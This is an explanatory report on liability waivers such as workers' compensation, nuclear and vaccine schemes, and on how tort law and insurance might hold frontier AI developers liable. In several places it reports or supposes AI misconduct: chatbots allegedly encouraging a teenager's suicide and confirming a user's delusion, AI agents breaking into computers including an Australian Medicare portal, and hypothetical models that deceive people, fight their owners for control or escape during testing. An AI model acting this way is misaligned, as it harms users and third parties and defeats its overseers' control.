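When sovereign immunity blocks a suit, the victim usually gets nothing in return. But lawmakers have also limited the right to sue in exchange for something, such as automatic payment for injured workers or a steady supply of vaccines. The people who lose their rights under these liability waivers seldom had much say in the terms. The quality of such a bargain depends largely on who pays for the harm and whether anyone still has a strong reason to prevent it.

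### Workers' compensation

In nineteenth-century America, a worker hurt on the job had to sue the employer for negligence. The employer could escape liability if the worker had also been careless, if a fellow worker had caused the accident, or if the worker had known about the danger when taking the job. Many injured workers therefore got little or nothing, but a few won large awards, and employers disliked the uncertainty. States began passing lasting workers' compensation laws in 1911, and Mississippi was the last to do so, in 1948.

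Under workers' compensation laws, workers give up the right to sue their employer for negligence, and the employer pays for on-the-job injuries no matter who was at fault. Workers typically receive medical care and about two thirds of their lost wages, up to a limit, but nothing for pain and suffering. They can still sue other companies, which is one reason asbestos suits such as Clarence Borel's targeted manufacturers rather than employers.

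Employers pay for workers' compensation insurance, but workers bore part of the cost. The economists Price Fishback and Shawn Kantor found that when the compensation laws took effect, wages in coal mining and lumber fell by much of the value of the new benefits, while unionized building workers lost less.

A small payment can deter better than a large one if it is much more certain. Suppose an injury costs a worker $100,000 and only one injured worker in five wins a negligence suit. The employer expects to pay $20,000 per injury. If workers' compensation pays $60,000 every time, the employer has three times as much financial reason to prevent the injury, even though no worker recovers the full loss.

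But this works only if an employer's premium depends on its own accidents. Insurers start from a base rate for each kind of work. A roofing firm with a $2 million payroll and a rate of $10 per $100 of wages would have a starting premium of $200,000 a year. The insurer then multiplies that premium by a factor that reflects the firm's recent claims, a practice called experience rating. A factor of 0.8 lowers the premium to $160,000, and a factor of 1.3 raises it to $260,000. Very small firms mostly pay the base rate, because a few years of their claims are weak evidence of how safe they are.

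There is fairly good evidence that experience rating prevents injuries. The economist John Ruser found in 1985 that reported injuries rose when states made benefits more generous, probably because workers had more reason to file claims, but rose less in large firms, whose premiums depend most on their own records. Reported injuries are an imperfect measure because an employer can also lower its premium by discouraging claims. Deaths are much harder to hide, and they fell in Ontario's construction and forestry industries after the province introduced experience rating there in the 1980s. Michael Moore and W. Kip Viscusi estimated in 1990 that deaths on the job in the United States would be up to a third higher without workers' compensation.

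The early results were mixed. Deaths from machinery seem to have fallen after states adopted the laws, but Fishback found that deaths in coal mines rose. Miners worked with little supervision and earned more if they dug faster, so mine owners may have found it cheaper to pay for accidents than to watch every miner.

Workers' compensation also handles disease much worse than injuries. A worker whose cancer appears thirty years after exposure may be unable to connect it to any job. J. Paul Leigh and James Marcin estimated that in 2007 the system covered only about a fifth of the total cost of work-related injury and illness. Workers, their families, health insurers and taxpayers bore the rest.

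### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s, the US government wanted private companies to build nuclear power plants, but insurers would cover only about $60 million of liability per plant. A government study in 1957 estimated that the worst accident could cause $7 billion in property damage. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that year. Each plant's owner had to buy all the private insurance available, the government promised another $500 million, and the law capped total liability at the combined $560 million. From 1975, Congress gradually replaced the public money for commercial plants with a pool funded by the industry.

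The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, licenses the plants and sets out the current sums in the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*:

- Each site must carry $500 million of private insurance. The average premium in 2025 was about $1.5 million a year.
- If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. This adds about $15 billion.
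- A court can order a surcharge of up to 5%, or about $7.9 million per reactor, which adds roughly $750 million more.

The total is a little over $16 billion. Beyond that, the law commits Congress only to consider whether to provide more. The American Nuclear Society, an association of nuclear engineers and scientists, points out that owners pay into the $15 billion pool only after an accident, and in annual installments.

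In exchange for giving up the right to collect anything above the cap, victims get a solvent source of payment up to that limit. They also don't have to prove negligence if the NRC formally declares an accident "extraordinary," which it has never done. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, insurers quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left. The NRC puts the insurers' total payments for claims and litigation at about $71 million. But about 2,000 people who said that radiation had made them ill lost in court because they couldn't prove it.

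Critics say the cap is a subsidy. The reactor's owner and the rest of the industry don't have to insure against damage above $16 billion, and a disaster could cause far more. In 2023, the Japanese government estimated the total cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at 23.4 trillion yen, then more than $150 billion.

The size of the subsidy depends on how likely such a disaster is. If an accident would leave $100 billion uncovered and has a one in 100,000 chance of happening per reactor each year, the subsidy is worth $1 million per reactor a year. At one in a million, it is worth $100,000. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated $22 million in 1990, but two other economists corrected their method in 1998 and got about a tenth of that. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant.

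Defenders of the Price-Anderson Act reply that no utility could pay for a major nuclear disaster anyway. Japanese law put no cap on what Fukushima's owner owed, and the company survived only because the state rescued it. If Congress abolished the cap, an owner that couldn't pay would still ignore much of the harm, and without the industry's compensation pool, American victims would have less money to collect from. This is a good argument that the act helps victims of all but the very largest accidents. But it doesn't show that there is no subsidy, because a company that can't pay for a disaster isn't paying the full cost of its risks either.

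The owner of a reactor still has strong reasons to avoid an accident. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, roughly 14 times what the insurers paid to the public and for legal costs, and the owner lost an almost new reactor. The pool also makes every owner partly liable for its competitors' accidents. After the 1979 accident, the industry created its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose ratings have influenced what owners pay to insure their property. Owners probably feared losing public support for nuclear power more than having to pay into the pool. The NRC can also shut down an unsafe plant, whatever its owner expects to pay in damages.

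Companies that run nuclear sites for the US government are better protected from liability than utilities are. The Energy Department indemnifies them up to roughly the total that covers a commercial plant, even if they were grossly negligent. Dow and then Rockwell ran the Rocky Flats plant near Denver, which made plutonium parts for bombs. In 1990, neighbors sued over plutonium on their land. The companies settled for $375 million in 2016, and the government covered it. With damages covered this way, fines and prosecutions have to provide most of the deterrence. Rockwell had separately paid $18.5 million after pleading guilty to environmental crimes, and since 1988 the department has been able to fine many contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules.

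### The vaccine program

Sensational television programs about injured children helped cause a surge of lawsuits in the 1980s over the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. Some manufacturers stopped making vaccines and others raised their prices, according to *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), an overview by the health policy research group KFF. In 1986 Congress created the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program to keep manufacturers in the market and pay injured people more quickly.

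*The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that someone who wants more than $1,000 for an injury from a covered vaccine must first file a petition against the government. Officials called special masters, who work much like judges, decide the case. A petitioner who rejects the result, or who has waited 240 days without a decision, can leave the program and sue the manufacturer or whoever gave the shot, but one who accepts the result can't. But even in court, the law bars damages for unavoidable side effects, and in 2011 the Supreme Court held that this rules out claims that a company should have designed a safer vaccine.

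The program makes causation easier to prove by using a table of injuries. If a listed injury, such as chronic arthritis after a rubella vaccine, appears within the listed time after vaccination, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. For any other injury, the petitioner has to present a medical theory, a logical chain of cause and effect, and suitable timing. The petitioner doesn't have to prove negligence in either case.

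Vaccine buyers pay for this through a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents. The money goes into a trust fund, which held $4.66 billion in September 2025.

The program had paid out about $5.6 billion by August 1, 2026, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the federal agency that runs it. By then the program had compensated 13,310 petitions and dismissed 13,360. For petitions filed from 2006 through 2024, it has compensated about two for every million doses distributed. A payment doesn't mean the vaccine caused the injury, because about 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government reached no such conclusion.

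Petitioners have received about 89 cents of every dollar the program has paid out, compared with 42 cents in the asbestos litigation. The program pays lawyers separately, often even when they lose, and they can't take a share of the award. But the HRSA figures imply that lawyers received 31% of payments in the 2025 fiscal year, partly because awards have become smaller. Neither of the program's figures includes what the government spends on its own lawyers and medical reviewers.

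The program has become slow. The average case takes two to three years, and more than 3,400 were pending in September 2025. The law allows only eight special masters, although petitions rose by 62% in the ten years to 2025. The award for a death has been $250,000 since the 1980s, and inflation has reduced its value by roughly two-thirds.

The tax gives manufacturers little incentive to make vaccines safer, because a manufacturer pays the same 75 cents however many people its vaccine injures. The pressure to keep vaccines safe comes mainly from the Food and Drug Administration, which licenses them, and from the risk of losing doctors' and parents' trust. A whooping cough vaccine with fewer side effects replaced the old one in the 1990s, after the lawsuits had mostly stopped. That suggests the liability shield didn't prevent improvement, though continued lawsuits might have produced the new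 vaccine sooner.

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, has called the program corrupt and wants it to cover more conditions, including autism. There is no credible evidence that vaccines cause autism, and the program rejected such claims after reviewing the research. In January 2026, Kennedy's department fired half of the commission that reviews changes to the program's injury table. The law professor Peter Grossi estimated in *Stress-Testing Proposals to Add Autism to the VICP* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that covering only the most severe autism would cost more than $30 billion a year, and that covering even 2% to 5% of those cases would exhaust the trust fund. Allies of Kennedy have also been moving cases out of the program so that they can sue drugmakers, according to *Autism Council Stacked With Panelists Who Question Vaccine Safety* (KFF Health News, 2026). The program could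 therefore fail by paying for injuries that vaccines don't cause, or by losing enough petitioners to bring back the lawsuits it replaced.

Other changes so far concern research and reporting. On October 8, 2026, the department announced a clinic to study people who become ill after vaccination and proposed paying doctors to file injury reports, as CIDRAP's *A vaccine injury initiative, a contested hepatitis B trial* reports.

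People injured by COVID-19 vaccines have received far less than those covered by the 1986 law, while manufacturers have stronger protection. Injured people must use a separate program for emergency products, which has no judges, doesn't pay lawyers and offers almost no way into court. By June 1, 2026, it had decided 8,004 claims and found 149 eligible for payment, less than 2%, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). In July 2026 the health department was preparing a table of COVID-19 vaccine injuries, which could make some of these claims easier to prove (Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table*).

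### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly done the same thing on the same approach. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) soon asked pilots to report such incidents, but few wanted to hand evidence of their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. So in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and the FAA can't use a report to punish the person who filed it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime.

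A pilot who breaks a rule and reports it within ten days also gets some protection if the FAA learns of the violation from another source. The FAA can still record the violation, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license. To qualify, the pilot must have broken the rule unintentionally and had no violation in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or a lack of competence.

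This bargain is narrower than the others because no victim loses the right to sue. The government gives up some penalties, mostly for mistakes it would never have heard about, in exchange for information. The protection reduces the problem described earlier, in which a company avoids investigating a danger because the findings could be used against it. NASA has received more than two million reports, and it issues alerts when they reveal a hazard such as a confusing chart or two radio beacons with similar names.

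It is hard to measure how many accidents this has prevented. Flying became much safer over the same decades for many other reasons. Reporting is also voluntary, so more reports may only mean that pilots have become more willing to file them. The information helps only if somebody acts on it. Pilots had complained to NASA for years about close calls with helicopters near Washington's Reagan National Airport before an airliner and an Army helicopter collided there in January 2025, killing 67 people. Investigators later found 85 very close encounters in just over three years of FAA records.

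### Payment for radiation victims

People who blamed their cancers on fallout from the Nevada nuclear tests had little bargaining power left after the courts rejected their claims. In 1990 Congress apologized to them in the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, which offered a fixed, taxpayer-funded sum to anyone who had lived in certain counties during the tests and later developed a listed disease. Anyone who accepts the money gives up all other claims over the exposure.

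Applicants don't have to prove that radiation caused their illness, so nobody has to solve the problem of specific causation by working out which cancers came from fallout. The drawback is that the government also pays people whom fallout never harmed, and pays everyone in the same category the same amount. According to the Justice Department's *AWARDS TO DATE 12/30/2025* (2025), by the end of 2025 the government had approved 27,310 of the older claims from people who lived downwind, or about 84% of those it had decided. These awards totaled $1.37 billion, or $50,000 each.

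A right that depends on a statute can disappear when the statute expires. Congress failed to renew the program in 2024, and claims closed after June 10 that year, as Silversmith reported for the news site AZ Mirror. In July 2025 Congress revived the program and raised the payment for people downwind to $100,000. It also added people the old law had left out, including New Mexicans exposed to the first atomic test in 1945. To qualify in New Mexico, a person must have spent at least a year there between September 1944 and November 1962 and had one of 19 cancers. KRWG's *New Mexicans receive first $100K payments under radiation exposure law* (2026) describes a retired educator who received the money 38 days after applying.

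The Justice Department (2026) announced that awards to newly eligible people passed $1 billion in November 2026. By then, people had filed more than 67,000 claims under the new law, and the government had approved more than 14,000, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Radiation Compensation Program Awards Top $1 Billion* (2026).

But the list of diseases still excludes some cancers, such as prostate and skin cancer, and applications close at the end of 2027. In July 2026, members of Congress from both parties announced a bill to add diseases, raise payments to $150,000 and extend the deadline by 15 years (KANW's *New Mexico advocates back effort to expand federal radiation exposure compensation program* (2026)).

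The program is better understood as corrective justice than as deterrence, because the government paid what it owed even though no court would make it pay. Most of the payments came decades after the tests ended, too late to deter the people responsible for them.

### What keeps people careful after the bargain

Only workers' compensation has been studied enough to say much about how a waiver affects safety, so any general conditions for a sound bargain are partly guesswork. The best-supported condition is that the party controlling the danger should still pay more when its safety record gets worse. Experience rating does this for employers. Congress once did something similar for vaccines by taxing them at different rates. The tax was originally $4.56 on a dose of the old whooping cough combination vaccine, which had caused the most lawsuits, but only 29 cents on a dose of polio vaccine.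 In 1997 Congress replaced these rates with a flat 75 cents, which was simpler but removed a reason to develop safer types of vaccine.

If the protected party's costs don't depend on its safety record, preventing harm is mostly up to a regulator. This is reasonable for vaccines and reactors, because government experts can test or inspect them and keep dangerous ones out of use. It is riskier in a young industry that understands its dangers better than any regulator does, which is one problem with proposed liability shields for AI developers.

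The protection should also not cover deliberate or reckless conduct. Pilots lose it if they break a rule on purpose, and many states let workers sue an employer who injures them intentionally. But Energy Department contractors keep their indemnity even when they are grossly negligent, so the government has to catch and punish such conduct itself.

Finally, victims need a reliable payment that keeps its value, or the waiver gradually becomes plain immunity. The NRC adjusts the nuclear industry's $158 million per reactor for inflation every five years. Raising the $250,000 paid for a death from a vaccine would take an act of Congress, and Congress hasn't passed one in nearly forty years.

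## How far can lawsuits control the companies that build advanced AI?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have no compensation scheme like those for vaccines and nuclear reactors, so people hurt by their products must rely mostly on ordinary tort law. Courts are only beginning to work out how that law applies to AI, and some of the most feared harms would be too large for any lawsuit to repair.

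### The law as it stands

According to Yale law professor Ramakrishnan's 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly covers AI developers in the United States today. A developer has to take reasonable care not to cause foreseeable physical injury, whether it is selling a chatbot, testing a model internally or guarding one against theft. But negligence law offers little protection against financial loss or emotional distress. If a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer may have no negligence claim. Vicarious liability doesn't obviously help either, because an AI agent is not a legal person that can commit a tort.

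Product liability claims can be easier for victims to win, since some versions require them to prove a defect but not carelessness. However, American courts haven't settled whether software is a product or a service. Even if an AI model counts as a product, these rules normally apply only to things a company has sold or distributed, so they may not cover a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it.

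Causation is a problem under either theory. If a developer skips a month of safety tests and its chatbot later gives a user dangerous medical advice, the user suing for negligence has to show that the tests would have prevented the injury. Nobody can yet trace that reliably through the inner workings of a model, but courts don't always need to. If a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the car's data, as Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, points out in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*.

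Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities would let victims recover damages without proving carelessness. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers if judges see AI as socially useful.

### The chatbot cases

The first important ruling came in a suit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. Bosman, Park and colleagues explain in *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* that the judge allowed product liability claims about the app itself but not about the ideas or expressions in it. For instance, failing to check users' ages would count as a defect in the app, but an opinion voiced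 by a character would not.

The judge also kept Google and Character.AI's two founders in the case. The Tech Justice Law Project, which worked on Garcia's side, said the court had found enough in the complaint to suggest that Google significantly helped the startup and knew of the dangers.

At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling didn't establish that the app was defective. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's suit and four related ones. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that the court never made a final decision on whether the chatbot was a product.

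OpenAI faces many more suits. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2025, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and that OpenAI compressed months of safety evaluation into one week to launch the model a day before a Google product. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for its effects on users' mental health. In February 2026, a San Francisco court consolidated twelve ChatGPT cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

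*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes how, in October 2026, four more people or families sued OpenAI in San Francisco and eight state attorneys general filed separate suits elsewhere. Florida had already sued in June. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely claiming that its products were safe, which may be easier to prove than showing that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

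Other cases concern people hurt by a ChatGPT user. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him. Her estate sued in state court and his in federal court. In April 2026, a federal judge let his estate's suit continue alongside hers, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The ruling decided only whether the two suits could run at once.

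OpenAI is also fighting suits over two mass shootings. In November 2026, it asked a Florida federal court to dismiss claims by survivors and victims' families from a 2025 attack at Florida State University (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). The same month, in litigation over a shooting in Canada, it told a California federal court that it doesn't share a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about a patient's credible threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). If the California court disagrees, developers could owe a duty to strangers whenever a user reveals a plan to hurt them.

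No jury appears to have decided any of these cases yet. When KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* on December 1, 2026, the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

### A suit to stop frontier development

Four nonprofits are asking a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing frontier AI before more harm occurs. They filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) in San Francisco in November, relying on California's ban on unlawful and unfair business practices. They quote the companies' own leaders, such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%. They also list incidents in which AI agents allegedly broke into other organizations' computers.

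In a suit under the California law, unlike a tort suit, a court can issue an injunction but cannot award damages, which suits plaintiffs who want to prevent a catastrophe. However, a private plaintiff can sue only if it has lost money or property as a result of the practice it is challenging. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organization can sometimes meet this test by showing that it had to divert resources to deal with the problem.

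The court hasn't ruled yet, and a complete halt seems unlikely. Judges are usually reluctant to use a general business law to settle a question of national policy, and an order against five companies wouldn't bind their foreign competitors. A narrower order about a particular dangerous practice would be easier to justify.

### New laws in Europe and the United States

American courts have not settled whether software is a product, but the European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as one. Member states must have it in their national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

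The directive covers physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, property damage and lost personal data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, and businesses can't bring claims under it. A company can usually escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defense could matter a great deal for AI, since developers often find out what a model can do only after training it.

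American changes have been narrower. California now bars developers from defending themselves by arguing that the AI acted on its own. It also lets people sue the operator of a companion chatbot if they are injured by certain violations of the state's rules for those chatbots. In Congress, the AI LEAD Act, introduced in 2025, would create a federal right to sue AI developers for product liability. In 2026 a House Democrat released a draft bill to make suing them easier, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Neither has become law, and bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

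### Making small accidents expensive

These laws would all leave the largest harms mostly uncompensated. A catastrophe could bankrupt the developer or, in the worst case, leave no working court to hear the claims. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes charging developers for that risk before a catastrophe happens. They would be strictly liable for harm their systems cause, and would pay punitive damages whenever a smaller accident showed that they had risked a far worse one.

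Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer will never pay $10 trillion. Suppose the same flaw has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $50 million accident, which the developer could pay for. For the developer to face the whole $100 million, the punitive award in the smaller case has to be

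(1/100,000 × $10 trillion) ÷ 1/100 = $10 billion

The punitive award is 200 times the compensation. It raises the developer's expected payments from $500,000, which covers only the small accident, to $100.5 million. A $20 million safeguard that halves both risks is then worth buying, because it reduces expected payments by about $50 million, compared with $250,000 without the punitive award.

Weil gives a simpler example in which an AI system lies to recruit people for a dangerous drug trial. A hundred people suffer $100,000 of harm each, and a jury decides that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Each victim would receive another $20 million, or $2 billion in total, which equals the expected harm of the catastrophe. But this award makes the developer face the full risk only if the harm to the trial participants was certain to happen. If that harm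 was unlikely, the award would have to be larger.

American law is a long way from this. State courts or legislatures could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness. But as Weil acknowledges, courts also dislike punitive awards that are many times the compensation, and state law can't remove that obstacle because it is partly constitutional. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. A punitive award of nine times $50 million would be $450 million, so the developer would face only 4.5% of the catastrophic risk in the example.

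The Court has occasionally allowed larger awards. In 1993 it upheld one of 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court explained that this meant potential harm to the plaintiff. Almost all the harm from a $10 trillion catastrophe would fall on people other than the plaintiff. Unless the Court changes its approach, an award of $10 billion in the example would probably not survive an appeal.

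The developer also needs to have $10 billion. The estimate matters just as much, because a jury that put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 would have to award $100 billion. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury would at least know how the system had failed. This is a fair answer to people who prefer regulation, but it doesn't make the estimate more accurate, and a regulator's mistake can be easier to correct than a verdict.

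The proposal also depends on small accidents that warn of large ones. If developers expect the first serious failure to be the catastrophe, they have no lawsuit over a smaller accident to fear. They might also spend money on preventing the small accidents instead of the catastrophe. In the example, suppose a $20 million filter cuts the chance of the small accident to 1 in 1,000 but leaves the catastrophe as likely as before. The filter would save the developer about $90 million in expected payments, almost twice as much as the safeguard that halves both risks. Weil doesn't think either problem is likely but accepts that they would justify other policies. The agent break-ins of 2026 suggest that warnings do happen, but not that they come before every kind of disaster.

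### Hanson's multiplier and Trout's fees

The economist Robin Hanson had a similar idea, which he set out in Overcoming Bias' *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so quickly that its owners lose control of it. Hanson finds this unlikely but wanted a policy that would cost little if he was right and help a lot if he was wrong. An AI owner would be strictly liable for certain harms and would pay

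D = (M + H) × F^N

where H is the harm, M is a fixed extra amount and F is a multiplier greater than one. N is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs are that the AI was improving itself, acted as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks, deceived people on purpose, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control or stole property, or that its owners monitored it negligently.

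If M is $10 million and F is 2, a $50 million accident with three warning signs would cost the owner $480 million. With all eight signs, it would cost about $15.4 billion. This is easier to apply than Weil's formula because a jury wouldn't have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. But somebody still has to choose M and F. The formula also gives every sign the same weight, although fighting for control is surely more alarming than being able to do many tasks. The same constitutional limits would apply if the extra money were punitive damages. Hanson would also make owners at substantial risk of liability carry insurance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is far more pessimistic about AI than Hanson, thought the scheme might help if countries enforced it worldwide.

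Cristian Trout, a researcher on AI insurance, proposed in 2024 that AI developers pay for catastrophic risks before any harm occurs. In a mandatory program, the government would indemnify developers against losses too large for private insurers and charge each a fee based on its risk. Experts, including the developers' own, would estimate the risk in surveys designed to reward honest answers. If they put a developer's yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe at 1 in 100,000, a fully risk-based fee would be $100 million a year. Trout would use the fees to help fund safety research.

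A fee doesn't need a warning accident, a solvent defendant or a punitive award, so it avoids the three main weaknesses of Weil's plan. It also differs from the Price-Anderson Act, under which nuclear reactor owners pay nothing for the risk above the cap. But the size of the fee depends on a survey of experts, who have very little data about catastrophes, and developers would have a strong incentive to influence the survey if that could lower their fees. Congress would also have to create the program and keep the fees high while the industry lobbied against them.

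### Why Ramakrishnan prefers negligence

Most legal scholars who write about AI want to replace negligence with something stricter. Ramakrishnan disagrees, partly because developers capture only some of the benefits of what they build. A model that helps thousands of hospitals and small businesses find security flaws may also help a criminal exploit one. Under strict liability, the developer might withhold the model even if it did more good than harm. The same problem arose with safer aircraft. A court applying negligence can consider the benefits to everyone. Weil would rather subsidize the beneficial work than let developers avoid paying for harm, which is a cleaner solution if governments know what to subsidize.

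Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about what negligence law covers. In a 2026 manuscript, Weil argues that it can't cover dangerous model behavior that nobody knows how to predict or prevent, because no reasonable precaution was available. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing such a model can itself be negligent, just as selling a drug that is too dangerous for anyone to take can be. Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had defended itself by calling its model's behavior unpredictable, a defense that would probably not go over well with a jury. Developers instead argue that they took reasonable precautions.

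Ramakrishnan's strongest economic argument is that negligence makes a judgment-proof developer more careful than strict liability does, as it did with the chemical plant. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion in assets can choose among three safety programs for a model that could do $200 billion of damage.

| Safety program | Price | Remaining risk | Expected total cost to the developer under strict liability | Expected total cost to everyone |
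|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic program. Under negligence, it chooses the advanced program if a court would accept that as reasonable care, because it then pays only $50 million. Ramakrishnan says negligence also gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive program, but the numbers don't support this very well. Escaping liability saves the developer at most 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million, while the comprehensive program costs $190 million more than the basic one. If courts insisted on the comprehensive program, as they should under the Hand formula, the developer would go back to the basic one. Negligence therefore only partly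 solves this problem.

Ramakrishnan proposes that courts develop negligence law in two ways. First, they should recognize a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them, even when the victim loses only money. Second, if a model clearly malfunctions, for example by urging a teenager to commit suicide, they should let a jury infer, without further evidence, that the developer was careless. Plaintiffs would then depend less on expert witnesses, who are hard to find because many independent specialists used to work for the developers or need their permission to study the models.

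### The Medicare portal

Any kind of liability can discourage a company from looking for dangers, for the reasons given earlier, and Ramakrishnan thinks this is especially worrying for AI. Most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, so the public depends on those companies to discover the risks. Liability can also affect how a developer releases a model. A developer that lets customers use a model only through its own servers may have records connecting the model to a cyberattack. If the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, victims will find it much harder to prove which model the attacker used.

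Victims also can't sue over an incident they don't know about. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal holding data from Medicare, the public health insurance program. The government didn't learn of it until September. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable."

The dates don't show why disclosure took three months, and fear of lawsuits may have had nothing to do with it. But during that time, Australian officials couldn't check what the agent had seen or decide whether to take legal action. Even with earlier disclosure, they might not have had a strong tort claim. Ramakrishnan describes a similar case, in which a model repeatedly enters someone's database without damaging it and the owner has to pay for an investigation. Tort law currently offers that owner no remedy, although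 the same conduct by a person might break federal anti-hacking law.

### A failing firm's last gamble

A large claim can make a developer more reckless while it waits for the trial. Ramakrishnan calls this gambling for resurrection, a term from finance. Suppose a developer has $5 billion and expects to lose a $20 billion suit. If it just waits, its owners will end up with nothing. It could instead rush out a new model that has a 10% chance of earning $40 billion and a 90% chance of earning nothing and doing another $10 billion of harm. On average the release makes the world $5 billion worse off. But the owners have a 10% chance of keeping $25 billion after the developer pays the first claim, and they lose nothing more if the gamble fails.

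Negligence reduces the temptation a little, because the developer might still win the first case and wouldn't want the jury to hear about new recklessness. To deal with this and with the reluctance to investigate, Ramakrishnan suggests four laws that legislatures might consider:

- A developer that loses a tort suit would pay extra damages if it had failed to discover and disclose the incident, or hadn't made reasonable efforts to.
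- It would also pay extra if it hadn't hired competent and credibly independent outsiders to look for that kind of risk.
- After a catastrophe, directors and officers of a developer that hadn't hired such outsiders would be personally liable for the harm.
- After a catastrophe, the developer would face penalties or extra damages, and its leaders personal liability, if it had failed to use a precaution that a comparable developer used and that might have prevented the harm.

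The third and fourth proposals are the most promising against gambling, because executives could lose their own fortunes even if the company was already doomed. That would work only if the company or an insurer could not pay on their behalf, as cities do for police officers. The fourth also gives courts a clear standard, but it might make developers keep quiet about their precautions so that nobody can compare them. The weakness of the first two is that a developer pays extra only if somebody sues and wins, and nobody will sue over an incident that stays secret. Ramakrishnan doubts that any set of liability rules can fully correct these incentives.

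### Will anyone insure AI?

Weil would require developers to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous. A developer could deploy a model only if an insurer agreed to cover it or the developer showed that it could pay claims itself. This would give someone more cautious than the developer a say in deployment, and the developer would start paying for the risk before any accident.

Insurers have so far been wary of covering AI. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude claims involving AI from policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Some insurers sell coverage for narrower problems, such as a company's losses from its chatbot's mistakes. But the Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs quote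 a November 2026 securities filing in which Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. American property and liability insurers together hold a surplus of roughly $1 trillion, a tenth of the loss in the worked example.

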